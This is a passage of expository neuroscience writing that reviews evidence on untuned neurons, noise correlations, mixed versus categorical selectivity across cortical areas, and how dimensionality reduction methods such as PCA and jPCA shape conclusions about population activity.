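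The clearest evidence of noise cancelling comes from the human hippocampus. In *Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons*, 36 patients with implanted electrodes held one or three pictures in mind for about two and a half seconds, then judged whether a test picture matched. Each picture belonged to one of five categories, such as animals, and "category neurons" fired at different rates for different categories while the patient looked at the pictures.

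The researchers also selected cells by a property unrelated to the pictures. Electrical activity in the hippocampus includes a slow theta rhythm, at 3 to 7 cycles per second, and a faster gamma rhythm whose strength rises and falls with the phase of the slow one. In 79 of 212 neurons, which the researchers called PAC neurons (for phase–amplitude coupling), firing during the memory period depended on this interaction between the two rhythms. Twenty-eight of the 79 were also category neurons, about as many as expected by chance. A decoder given only the other 51 named the category correctly 26 percent of the time, not significantly better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. A decoder given the category neurons reached 73 percent.

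Yet adding a PAC neuron to a group of recorded cells improved the decoding of the remembered category. This improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the trials to remove noise correlations. Taking all the PAC neurons out of the groups lowered accuracy only when the correlations were intact, and taking out only the PAC neurons that were not category neurons caused a similar loss. Taking out randomly chosen neurons of other types lowered accuracy even after the shuffle, as expected of cells that contribute through their own tuning.

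Decoding categories from the 51 cells was 26 percent accurate, which is slightly above chance, so it is only weak evidence that the cells have no tuning. The shuffle is much better evidence that tuning is not how they help, but only in the hippocampus. In the amygdala, PAC neurons still improved decoding after the shuffle, so some of their contribution there must come from tuning.

The study also measured the angle between the direction in which activity changed with the category (the signal) and the direction in which noise varied most. The closer this angle is to 90 degrees, the less the noise interferes with the signal, and at 90 degrees it does not interfere at all. The angle was about 69 degrees with the correlations intact and smaller without them, so correlated noise in this population was easier to separate from the signal than independent noise would have been.

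### Information in the gaps between spikes

A cell whose firing rate is uninformative can also respond to the stimulus through the timing of its spikes. If it fires every 100 milliseconds for one tone and alternates gaps of 20 and 180 milliseconds for another, it fires 10 spikes per second in both cases. In *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* (2019), Insanally, Carcea and colleagues used the gaps between spikes to decode what rats had heard and how they responded.

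They trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port after a 4 kHz tone and to ignore six other tones, from 0.5 to 32 kHz. The rats responded to 88 percent of target tones and 7 percent of the others. They recorded 103 neurons in auditory cortex and 74 in a frontal area called FR2. They called a neuron "non-classically responsive" if its average firing neither changed significantly after the tone nor ramped steadily up or down during the trial. Of the recorded neurons, 64 in auditory cortex and 43 in FR2 met this definition.

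Under this definition, a cell can be classically responsive without distinguishing between stimuli. A cell that fired equally strongly for every tone would qualify, although its response would not help tell the target from other tones. To count as ramping, a cell needed a correlation above 0.5 as well as statistical significance, so one with a shallow but real ramp could still count as non-classically responsive. Insanally and colleagues also point out that other sounds or tasks might evoke classical responses in these cells.

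Their decoder compares how often each gap between spikes occurs on different kinds of trial. In a hypothetical cell, gaps of about 70 milliseconds make up 12 percent of all gaps on target trials and 10 percent on other trials. If the decoder starts from even odds, one such gap raises the probability of a target to 12/22, or 55 percent, and a second raises it to 59 percent. Later gaps may lower it again. In real cells, the relationship between gap length and trial type can be complicated. In one auditory neuron, gaps shorter than 50 milliseconds indicated a non-target tone, gaps of 50 to 100 milliseconds indicated a target, and longer gaps indicated a non-target.

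| Cells | Number | With significant stimulus information | With significant choice information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory, classically responsive | 39 | 19 | 21 |
| Auditory, non-classically responsive | 64 | 18 | 21 |
| Frontal, classically responsive | 31 | 20 | 22 |
| Frontal, non-classically responsive | 43 | 10 | 11 |

About a quarter of the non-classically responsive cells carried significant information about the stimulus, compared with more than half of the others. A quarter is well above the 5 percent expected by chance, but the decoder still detected no significant information in most cells with no obvious response. This decoder, which used the gaps between spikes, usually performed better than a standard one based on firing rates that change over the trial. But for cells in the frontal area that did not respond to the tone, its advantage in decoding the stimulus was not significant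 (p = 0.096).

The team then reanalysed data that Rodgers and DeWeese had collected for a different purpose. In that experiment, rats heard two sounds at once and had to act on the location of one or the pitch of the other, depending on the context. The original analysis had found information about the current rule in cells whose firing before the sounds differed between contexts. Insanally and colleagues decoded the rule from cells whose firing did not differ, and found these cells significantly more informative than those used in the original analysis. However, their decoder uses far more detail about the firing than a comparison of average rates does.

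*eLife* published its reviewers' comments on the first version of the paper, *Nominally non-responsive frontal and sensory cortical cells encode task-relevant variables via ensemble consensus*. The reviewers objected that the cells clearly do respond, by changing the timing of their spikes, and the team dropped "non-responsive" from the title. The reviewers also noted that Leavitt's and Zylberberg's results support a stronger claim, since a cell in those studies can contribute without carrying any information of its own. The rat result is not an example of noise cancelling, because the decoder treats cells as independent and ignores noise correlations, so whatever it finds in a group must come from the individual cells.

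Another of the reviewers' objections concerns whether a brain could use the code. The decoder recalculates its table of gaps between spikes every tenth of a second during a trial, so a cell reading the same spikes would have to keep changing its rule. Insanally and colleagues replied that each gap comes to indicate the same thing across a group of cells during a trial, and that this shared code might be what the next area reads. They had found more of this consistency on correct trials than on errors. They also showed that cortical cells can respond differently to inputs with the same overall rate but different timing, so reading such a code is at least physically possible.

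### Correlations that destroy information

If flat cells help through noise correlations, the overall effect of those correlations matters, and much of the evidence suggests that they make decoding worse. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off-states in working memory maintenance*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys while they remembered a location. They compared decoding from neurons recorded on the same trial with decoding from shuffled trials, which lack these correlations. Accuracy on the real trials was significantly lower in 7 of 13 sessions, higher in one, and no different in the other five. The differences were small.

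One likely cause is that information about the location rose and fell across the whole population at once. In periods when a decoder had low confidence, the cells' tuning curves were about 78 percent shallower. A flat cell whose activity varied with these lapses could indicate when a decoder should give the other cells less weight, but it could not restore the signal they had lost.

The comparison covers every correlation in the population, so harmful correlations between selective cells could outweigh a real contribution from flat ones. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the human result, but it shows that researchers can't assume a flat cell is useful just because its noise correlates with a neighbour's.

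Some noise is also beyond the reach of flat cells. Noise that mimics a change in the stimulus, called information-limiting noise, leaves them unaffected, so their spikes give no clue to it. If I₀ is the information a population would have without such noise and L is the ceiling the noise imposes, the actual information is

I = I₀ / (1 + I₀/L)

With L = 100 and I₀ = 300, in arbitrary units, the population has 75 units of information. If flat cells raise I₀ by a third, to 400, the total rises only to 80, a gain of 7 percent.

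*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations* reports signs of such a ceiling in the mouse. The researchers recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of four mice as they watched faint stripes drift in one of eight directions. On average, 34 percent of the cells had no appreciable tuning, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because they might contribute information through noise correlations. A few hundred neurons are a small sample of visual cortex, so any estimate of the ceiling depends on extrapolation.

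### From decodable to used

Some of the evidence that animals use these cells comes from links between neural activity and behaviour. In the human study, noise correlations between PAC neurons and category neurons were stronger when patients answered quickly than when they answered slowly. The difference was significant when patients held three pictures in mind but not when they held one, which fits the researchers' view that PAC neurons help when memory load is high. In the rats, groups of neurons predicted errors better when they included more non-classically responsive cells.

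The rats made few errors, so on most trials they made a nose poke after a target tone and not after any other tone. A cell that reflected the coming movement would therefore appear to carry information about the tone. Errors are particularly useful here because they are the trials on which the movement did not match the tone. Insanally and colleagues used a regression to separate tone from movement and concluded that the cells carried information about both. But the reviewers worried that activity in auditory cortex might simply reflect a choice the rat had already made.

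The animal's state could also explain the links with errors and reaction times. A drowsy or distracted animal will probably perform worse, and its neurons will probably coordinate their activity less well, even if the cells in question have no effect on the choice. In the human study, PAC neurons fired more on correct trials than on incorrect ones, which we would expect whether they supported memory or merely reflected the patient's engagement.

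Silencing an area can show whether a task depends on it, but not which of its cells matter. Insanally and colleagues infused muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, into the auditory cortex or FR2 on both sides of the brain. The rats performed worse in both cases, although they could still move and feed normally. The drug suppresses every cell it reaches, so losing the classically responsive ones could account for the whole effect. The first version of the paper included a model network in which silencing the non-responsive units impaired performance, but the team removed it after the reviewers said it had little bearing on the data.

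Later work from the group came closer to showing whether the brain uses these cells. Hou, Sidleck and colleagues (2025) recorded from auditory cortex and a frontal area called M2 while mice learned a task with tones and then relearned it after the tones' meanings changed. They reported the results in a conference abstract, *Frontal and sensory cortical dynamics during flexible auditory behavior*. Non-classically responsive cells became more prominent in auditory cortex during periods of rapid learning. When the team used light to silence the inputs from M2, the mice had trouble relearning, and auditory cortex failed to recruit these cells. The researchers concluded that non-classically responsive cells in auditory cortex are critical for flexible behaviour.

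The manipulation does not establish that conclusion. Silencing the inputs changed both the cells and the behaviour, but it may have impaired learning in some other way, with the missing cells as a side effect. In similar experiments on auditory cortex during reversal learning, silencing inputs from M2 also made it harder to decode the tone from groups of classically responsive cells, and some cells that had not responded to the tones began to respond. Because silencing has such broad effects, it cannot show which type of cell the mouse needed.

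Even a whole brain area can carry information that an animal can do without. Monkeys with damage to prefrontal area 8A on both sides become much worse at choosing a stimulus according to an instruction, but they perform normally on tests of working memory. Leavitt's 2012 recordings during a memory task came from this area. Area 8A may still contribute to working memory in a healthy monkey, because other regions may take over after the damage. But decoding a remembered location more accurately from its cells is not enough to show that those cells improve the monkey's memory.

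Some neural populations already carry far more information than the animal appears to use, which is the most serious difficulty for the claim that brains benefit from noise cancelling. In *High precision coding in mouse visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and Pachitariu recorded about 20,000 neurons at once while mice viewed oriented patterns. A decoder could distinguish orientations 0.3 degrees apart. Published behavioural thresholds for mice are roughly 30 degrees, about 100 times larger.

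Thresholds are inversely proportional to the square root of information, so the hundredfold gap between the decoder's threshold and the mouse's corresponds to about 10,000 times more information in the recorded cells than in the animal's choices. If cells with flat tuning added a third to the information, the decoder's threshold would improve from 0.30 to 0.26 degrees, which would hardly help a mouse that needs 30 degrees.

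*High precision coding in visual cortex* (Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues, 2021), the later version of the study, extended the recordings to as many as 50,000 neurons and found that visual cortex did not contribute to the variability of mice's behaviour in a discrimination task. If noise in visual cortex doesn't cause a mouse's mistakes, cancelling it will not prevent them.

The gap might be misleading. A decoder fitted to thousands of neurons uses all of them at once, while the cells that guide the choice may receive signals from only a small and poorly weighted subset. Within that subset, a few unselective cells could matter a lot. Orientation in a clearly visible pattern is also easy for visual cortex to represent, whereas the memory of three pictures is held by far fewer selective cells and may leave less information to spare. Still, the gap means that we can't assume an improvement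 in decoding is likely to improve behaviour.

### An experiment that could settle it

Testing whether the brain uses this information would require changing the activity of neurons without selectivity while leaving selective ones alone. Two-photon optogenetics makes this possible in principle. Focused light activates chosen cells that carry a light-sensitive protein, while a microscope records their neighbours. A researcher would first record a few hundred neurons in a trained mouse and find those that improve a decoder only when noise correlations are intact. Repeating each stimulus enough times would put an upper limit on any hidden tuning, which is more informative than failing to detect it.

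Silencing those cells is the obvious next step, but it could bias the mouse towards one choice even if the stimulus were no harder to distinguish. If a flat cell normally fires 12 spikes and the brain subtracts half of its excess, silencing the cell shifts the result by 6 spikes on every trial. Holding its count at 12 on every trial would be a better test, because it would preserve the average and remove only the information about shared noise. Accuracy should then fall to what the selective cells support on their own.

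Adding spikes gives a more specific prediction. With a weight of −0.5, four extra spikes in the flat cell should affect the choice as if the selective cell had fired two fewer. A mouse that reports a strong stimulus when the selective cell fires fast should therefore report a weak one slightly more often. Adding spikes to flat cells that don't contribute to the decoder should not have this effect. If the brain ignores flat cells, adding spikes to either group should give the same result.

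The researcher must monitor the selective cells throughout, since adding spikes to one cell can excite or inhibit others. The researcher would probably also have to stimulate a group of nonselective cells together, because mice in the barrel cortex experiments needed about 14 active neurons to notice anything. The task must also be one in which noise in the recorded area causes mistakes, which was apparently not true of the discrimination task used by Stringer and colleagues.

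## Whether neurons mix variables at random or in organised groups

A cell with no average preference for any variable may still respond to a combination of variables, like the cell in the last section that fired for red dots moving left and green dots moving right. Such mixed selectivity is common in the prefrontal cortex. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the mixtures fall into a few types or whether nearly every cell has its own. Part of the disagreement is about what a brain would gain from mixing.

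### What a third neuron adds

Suppose neuron 1 fires one spike if fact A is true, and neuron 2 fires one spike if fact B is true. There are 2⁴, or 16, ways to divide the four combinations of true and false into "yes" and "no". A third neuron that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a cut-off can make 14 of these divisions. With both weights set to 1, a cut-off of 0.5 gives "A or B" and a cut-off of 1.5 gives "A and B".

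The cell cannot compute "exactly one is true" or the reverse. To fire when only A is true, it needs a weight on neuron 1 that exceeds the cut-off, and to fire when only B is true, it needs the same for neuron 2. The cut-off can't be negative, because the cell must not fire when neither is true and the sum is zero. The two weights added together therefore also exceed the cut-off, so the cell fires when both are true. Adding a third neuron that fires only when A and B are both true solves the problem.

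| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 2 × neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| False | True | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True | True | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.5 on the last column picks out "exactly one is true", and the later cell can now make all 16 divisions. With two neurons, the four combinations are the corners of a square in state space, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Adding the third neuron makes them the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any group of corners from the rest.

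Neuron 3 helps because its mixing is nonlinear. It responds to A and B together but to neither alone. A neuron that fired one spike for A, one for B and two for both would also be mixed, but only linearly. It would not help, because the later cell can already add the outputs of neurons 1 and 2.

However, nonlinear mixing can make it harder for a later cell to generalise. Suppose each of four neurons fires for just one of the four combinations of A and B. A later cell could again make all 16 divisions. But if it was trained to detect A only on examples where B was false, it would have learned weights for two neurons that are both silent whenever B is true, so it could not use what it learned to detect A then. With neurons 1 and 2 alone, what it learned would still work when B was true.

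The four neurons in that example mix variables nonlinearly, yet they are perfectly organised, with one type for each combination. Cells that mix variables linearly can have random weights. So evidence of nonlinear mixing is not evidence against groups, although discussions often conflate nonlinear mixing with a lack of groups. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) treat mixed cells that form categories and mixed cells that don't as separate cases in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*.

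### Two objects in order

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues presented the best-known evidence that brains use nonlinear mixing. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects, drawn from a set of four, and the order in which they appeared. On some trials the monkey then judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and on others it picked out the objects in their original order. The 12 possible sequences and two kinds of test gave 24 conditions.

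The researchers first altered the data so that each cell's average firing no longer depended on one aspect of the task, such as the kind of test. They could still decode that aspect from the population. Two cells are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose one cell fires when B is true, and the other fires when exactly one of A and B is true. Averaged over B, neither cell's firing depends on A. But the two cells together determine A, because A is true whenever exactly one of them fires and false otherwise.

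No weighted sum of these two cells' responses can separate A from not-A, because each cell's average response is the same for both, and so the average of any weighted sum is too. The decoder has to identify which combination occurred and infer A from that. This information doesn't depend on noise correlation between the cells, so it would survive shuffling the trials, the test that revealed noise cancelling in the human hippocampus.

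Rigotti and colleagues then examined the dimensionality of the population's responses, which is the number of directions needed to describe the average responses to all 24 conditions. If every cell only added up separate effects of the test, the first object and the second object, eight directions would be enough (one for the overall level, one for the test and three for each object). Cells that mix these variables nonlinearly can need as many as 24. Dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell sharply when they made errors, although the researchers could still decode which objects the monkey had seen. On error trials, the population therefore seems to have lost mainly its responses to combinations of variables.

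*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* found a similar loss in mice. The mice had to combine an earlier cue with a later one to know which way to turn for a reward, and the correct direction followed the "exactly one" rule. In the retrosplenial cortex, information about the correct direction was 86 percent lower per cell on error trials than on correct ones. The mice completed both kinds of trial with similar timing, so they had probably not stopped paying attention. However, this does not show that missing information caused the errors, because a cell that reflects the coming turn would also stop matching the correct direction whenever the mouse turned the wrong way.

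The link between nonlinear mixing and errors may not be general. In *Emergence of Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, Dang and colleagues (2021) recorded from monkeys before and after they learned working memory tasks. The researchers found no evidence that nonlinear mixing predicted performance. Training modestly increased the share of nonlinearly mixed cells in tasks about locations but not in tasks about shapes.

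### How much nonlinear mixing is there?

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) give a separate reason to expect neurons to serve several tasks. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40 percent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each of those neurons served only that task, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three tasks. This is a persuasive argument that neurons must serve several tasks, but a neuron could do that while representing only one variable in each.

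Mixing is also very easy to produce. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so that training changes only the output weights. It reports that 99.9 percent of the network's 1,000 units responded to a combination of the choice and the phase of the task in a way that separate effects could not explain. A brain would therefore need no special design to get nonlinear mixing, and finding mixed cells is weak evidence of how a circuit is organised.

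Real populations mix variables much less thoroughly than the reservoir does. Bausch and colleagues found very few human neurons that responded to particular pairings of picture and question. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found that when primates compared numbers, some prefrontal cells were selective for only one variable (the number, its position in the sequence or the decision), while others mixed them.

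The amount of nonlinear mixing also differs between areas, apparently according to their function. In *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, Zhou, Rosen and colleagues (2021) trained monkeys to report whether two stimuli shown one after the other belonged to the same category. With two categories, this is the exclusive-or problem with the answers reversed, so a weighted sum of cells that each encode only one stimulus's category can't solve it. The prefrontal cortex played the leading role in the decision and combined the visible stimulus with the remembered one more nonlinearly than the parietal area LIP, which seemed more involved in evaluating the stimuli.

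### Rats that heard clicks and saw flashes

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats to find out whether mixed cells form groups (*A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*). The rats judged whether a series of clicks, flashes or both came at a high or a low rate, and reported their answer by going to one side or the other. The activity of many cells varied with both the rat's choice and the modality of the evidence (sound, light or both).

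The researchers designed new tests for groups, one of which compares each cell with its nearest neighbours, the cells that respond most like it. In a simplified version, each cell becomes an arrow whose horizontal part shows how strongly its firing depends on the choice and whose vertical part shows the same for the modality. Cells of the same type point in nearly the same direction. If twelve arrows point in random directions, the angle between an arrow and its nearest neighbour averages 15 degrees. If the twelve cells belong to four tight groups, the angle might be 2 or 3 degrees. The test compares the typical angle in the data with the angle for random arrows. Real analyses make the same comparison with more than two axes, which changes the angle expected for random arrows.

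Raposo and colleagues found that task variables and the time course of responses were distributed across the cells at random, with no evidence that the cells formed categories. Population activity also varied along different directions while a rat was deciding and while it was moving. They concluded that one network can support both deciding and moving because later areas decode its activity according to the animal's current needs.

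A test like this can miss a small group of neurons in a large population, and it cannot find groups that differ in something the experimenter did not vary. The data came from five rats doing one task. A negative result from one brain area and one task can't rule out groups in general, but it is strong evidence against large, distinct groups for choice and modality in that area.

### Distinct types in the orbitofrontal cortex

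In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019), Hirokawa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about a different part of the rat's brain. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area implicated in economic choices, while rats made decisions based on both what they perceived and how much reward each option offered. A clustering method that did not use the researchers' theories sorted the cells into distinct groups by their responses. Each group's response profile matched one variable in a simple model of the rats' choices, such as the confidence that a choice was right.

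They also identified cells by their wiring. Orbitofrontal neurons that project to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions, carried a sustained signal about one variable, the integrated value of the option. Because anatomy defined this group, the finding doesn't depend on a clustering method. An area that receives one kind of signal along its own pathway doesn't have to separate that signal from the mixed activity of the whole population.

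Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, also found groups. They sorted the cells twice, once by how similar their responses were, without reference to any variable, and once by the variable that best explained each cell's responses. If the cells form one group per variable, both methods should put the same cells together. The researchers measured the agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical sortings and about 0 for sortings that agree only by chance.

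The second sorting, which assigns every cell to its best variable, would prove little on its own because it produces "types" in any data. This is a reason to be cautious about *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, which reports that 20 independently trained artificial networks all developed units for the value of an offer, the value of the chosen option and the choice itself. The agreement is striking, but it only concerns which variables the units correlate with, and several of those variables were correlated with each other.

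Assuming that each cell encodes only one variable may distort an analysis less than it appears to. Livi, Zhang and colleagues had made this assumption when they reported that layers 2/3 and 5 of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex represent different decision variables. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2026), they repeated the analysis with a regression that allowed each cell to encode any number of variables, and the organisation by layer did not depend on the assumption. The circuit can therefore be organised by layer whether or not each cell encodes a single variable.

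### Forty-three areas and one task

These studies are hard to compare because they differ in species, brain area, task and statistical test. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) held most of these factors constant in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*. They used recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice on the same task with the same equipment. A striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. In some blocks of trials the patch appears on the left 80 percent of the time, and in others it appears on the right 80 percent of the time.

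The analysis covered 13,733 neurons from 43 areas of the cortex and went roughly as follows:

1. Fit a regression that predicts each cell's activity from eight variables: the block, the patch's side and contrast, the choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue.
2. Add up each variable's effect over the course of the trial, so that eight numbers describe the cell.
3. Within one area, use a standard algorithm called k-means to divide the cells into clusters.
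4. Score how well separated the clusters are.
5. Generate artificial cells from a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and covariances, cluster and score them in the same way, and repeat many times.

The score in step 4 is called the silhouette. For one cell it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the cell's average distance from the others in its own cluster and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. If b is only 1.25, it is 0.2. The artificial cells are essential because k-means will divide any cloud of points into clusters, including a cloud with no gaps in it. Only if the real cells score higher than the artificial ones do the researchers call an area categorical. Dubreuil's team had used a similar comparison on artificial networks.

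Of the individual areas, only primary sensory areas were categorical. When the researchers pooled neurons from the whole cortex, groups appeared that reflected its large-scale anatomy. A study that records across a boundary between areas could therefore find groups that exist in neither area alone. The published version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 under a slightly different title. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Stefano Fusi, one of the paper's senior authors, describes specialised neurons as exceptions to the rule.

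Posani and colleagues also explain why grouping should affect what a later cell can read. Suppose an area has 24 conditions to distinguish, but its cells fall into five groups and all the cells in a group respond identically. Five numbers then describe the whole population, however many cells it has, so its dimensionality can't exceed five. In the recordings, dimensionality rose from sensory to cognitive areas, as this predicts. Yet every area reached over 90 percent of the maximum on a measure of how many different classifications a linear readout can make, the same kind of count as the 14 out of 16 above. So even in the categorical areas, cells within a group must differ enough to keep most classifications possible.

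The survey settles part of the argument. Its findings match Raposo's result in the parietal cortex and extend it to much of the rest of the cortex, with a far larger sample. It doesn't explain Hirokawa's result, because it found no categorical coding within the mouse's orbitofrontal areas. The difference may be due to the tasks. Hirokawa's rats chose between rewards of different sizes, while the consortium's mice got the same amount of water for every correct turn, and cells can't separate into groups by a variable that hardly changes. Fusi's group says it wants to test whether neurons look more specialised in some tasks than in others, and is already working with Ueli Rutishauser's group at Caltech on the same question in humans.

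Measurement may also blur real groups. The regression explained on average only about 16 percent of the variance in a cell's activity, so each of the cell's eight numbers is uncertain, and enough uncertainty makes neighbouring clusters look like one. Noise can't have hidden every group, since the method did find some in primary sensory areas. Adding up effects over the trial also discards their timing, so two cells that respond to the choice half a second apart can look the same.

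### Order without groups

Cells can be organised along a continuous scale without forming groups. Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, recorded 694 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys that had to remember a location and also saw a cue showing the size of the reward. They measured how slowly each cell's firing fluctuated while the monkey only looked at a central spot. In the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the slower half of the cells carried information about the location for longer than the faster half, although both halves distinguished locations equally well while the location cue was on the screen.

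Cells in the monkeys' task also mixed variables over time. When the reward cue came after the location, many cells stopped representing the location and began to represent the reward, even though the monkey still needed the location to respond correctly. A single label for the whole trial would misdescribe these cells. A clustering test might correctly find no categories here, but a property measured outside the task still predicted something about each cell's role.

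Population activity can be orderly however the individual neurons respond. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) found separate directions for value and choice in the activity of macaque orbitofrontal neurons, whose individual responses were complex. A later brain area could recover either variable by weighting the neurons' activity appropriately, without any neuron being devoted to that variable.

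An artificial network can develop both specialised and mixed stages. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) describes a convolutional network that learned to reproduce people's choices and reaction times in a task about the direction of a target. In its middle layers, different groups of units responded to different directions. In later convolutional layers, single units were less selective, and the code was more distributed and higher-dimensional. This resembles the trend in the mouse cortex, except that dimensionality fell and selectivity rose again in the network's last layer, which had to produce an answer.

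### Matching neurons between brains

If each cell mixes variables at random, a single cell's axis in state space is no more meaningful than any other direction, and rotating all the axes together would change nothing important. Khosla, Williams and their co-workers tested this in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) by asking whether cells in one brain have close counterparts in another.

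Suppose a set of pictures varies by equal amounts in two uncorrelated properties, x and y. In the first animal, one neuron's response equals x and another's equals y. If a second animal has the same two kinds of neuron, each neuron in the first correlates perfectly with one in the second. If the second animal's axes are instead rotated by 45 degrees, its neurons respond as (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, and the x neuron's best match has a correlation of only 0.71. A linear decoder can still recover x and y exactly, so comparing the animals by what can be decoded would show no difference.

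The test compares the real matches with the matches after random rotations. If each brain's axes were an arbitrary rotation of some shared code, the real matches would be no better than the rotated ones. Khosla and colleagues found that the real matches were better, in both vision and hearing, for brains and for convolutional networks. The axes of networks trained on natural images and sounds also lined up with those of the brain's sensory areas. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which builds on this work, describes this as an alignment of single units, filters or voxels.

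A voxel is a small block of tissue in a brain scan, and its signal averages over a very large number of neurons. Two people's voxels might match because their cortex has similar maps, with patches for faces or speech in similar places. Such a match would be weak evidence about how individual cells are tuned. This problem doesn't arise in artificial networks, where each unit can be measured separately. Functions such as the ReLU also act on each unit separately, so a rotated copy of a layer would no longer compute the same thing. This is a reason to expect variables to align with individual units.

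The result is consistent with the survey of the mouse cortex. The evidence of matches comes from areas that handle sight and sound, and the survey also found specialised cells in sensory areas, though only in the primary ones. Axes can also be special without cells forming groups. Certain mixtures could be more common than others, and the same ones in every brain, while the cells are still spread too evenly for a clustering test to separate them. Matches between sensory areas don't show whether prefrontal axes are special in this sense.

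*Contravariance Theory* proposes that the matches occur because the constraints of a task give rise to special axes. It predicts that if a task is hard enough, two systems need only perform it equally well to end up similar, even at the level of single units. Pagan's rats solved the same task in different ways, which is hard to reconcile with any broad version of this idea. The theory might still hold for recognising natural images, which is far more demanding than comparing clicks.

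## Whether low-dimensional activity belongs to the brain or to the analysis

Most population studies discard most of state space before interpreting the data. Mante and colleagues, for example, reduced their prefrontal recordings to twelve directions before plotting a trajectory. Researchers often find that a few directions account for most of a population's activity, but they disagree about what that means. Mark Humphries distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing the number of dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of a complicated recording, from a strong one, that it reveals how the circuit actually computes. He shows that innocuous-looking analysis choices can make either principle appear true.

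### Counting dimensions

The usual tool is principal component analysis. It finds the direction in state space along which the recorded points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on until there are as many directions as neurons. These directions, called principal components, are the eigenvectors of the neurons' covariance matrix, and each one's eigenvalue, λ, is the variance along it.

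A principal component can account for most of the variance without separating the stimuli. In the first section's example of two neurons and four trials, the first component accounts for 92 percent of the variance because both neurons' counts rise and fall together, but no cut-off along it separates stimulus A from stimulus B. The second component accounts for only 8 percent but sorts all four trials by stimulus, so a researcher who kept only the first would discard the component that distinguishes A from B.

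One common measure of dimensionality is the participation ratio:

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If three components have variances of 8, 1 and 1, then D is 10²/66, or about 1.5. If all three variances are equal, D is 3. Another common measure is the number of components needed to reach some share of the variance. With variances of 8, 1 and 1, one component is enough to reach 80 percent and two are needed to reach 90 percent, so the result depends on the threshold the researcher picks.

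The number of recorded neurons matters too. Suppose N neurons have equal variance, and r² is the average squared correlation between pairs. The formula then becomes

D = N / (1 + (N − 1)r²)

With r² = 0.01, the participation ratio is 9.2 for 10 neurons, 50 for 100 and 91 for 1,000, and it cannot exceed 100 however many neurons are recorded. Dimensionality therefore seems to grow by nearly one with each neuron added to a small recording and to stop growing in a large one.

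Both patterns appear in real data. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that the dimensionality of activity in the sensory cortex of alert rats grew linearly with the number of neurons, and that it grew faster between trials than during stimulation. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolates from recordings with several Neuropixels probes to larger populations and finds that the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The extrapolation assumes that the measured correlations are typical of the larger population.

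### Rotations during reaching

The best-known claim about low-dimensional activity concerns the motor cortex. The population vector reflects an older view that each cell's firing represents something about the movement, such as its direction or speed. But many motor cortex cells have complicated responses, and a cell's preferred direction can reverse between preparing a reach and making it. The alternative view is that the population is a dynamical system, meaning that its present state largely determines how it will change next. Yin and Andersen (2025) describe a strong form of this hypothesis, in which outside inputs during the movement are negligible and the initial state determines the whole trajectory. Preparing a reach would then mean bringing the population to the right initial state.

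In 2012, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, reported evidence for the dynamical view. They analysed 469 single neurons from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys, and another 364 recordings from implanted arrays, some of them from clusters of cells. The monkeys made between 27 and 108 kinds of reach, depending on the data set. The analysis, called jPCA, worked roughly like this:

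1. Average each neuron's firing over repeats of the same reach, and take the 200 milliseconds that begin when preparation gives way to movement.
2. Use principal component analysis to reduce the population to six directions.
3. Calculate the velocity ẋ of the state x at each moment, that is, how fast and in which direction it is moving in this six-dimensional space.
4. Find the skew-symmetric matrix M for which Mx best matches ẋ across all moments and reaches.
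5. Plot the activity in the plane where M produces the fastest rotation.

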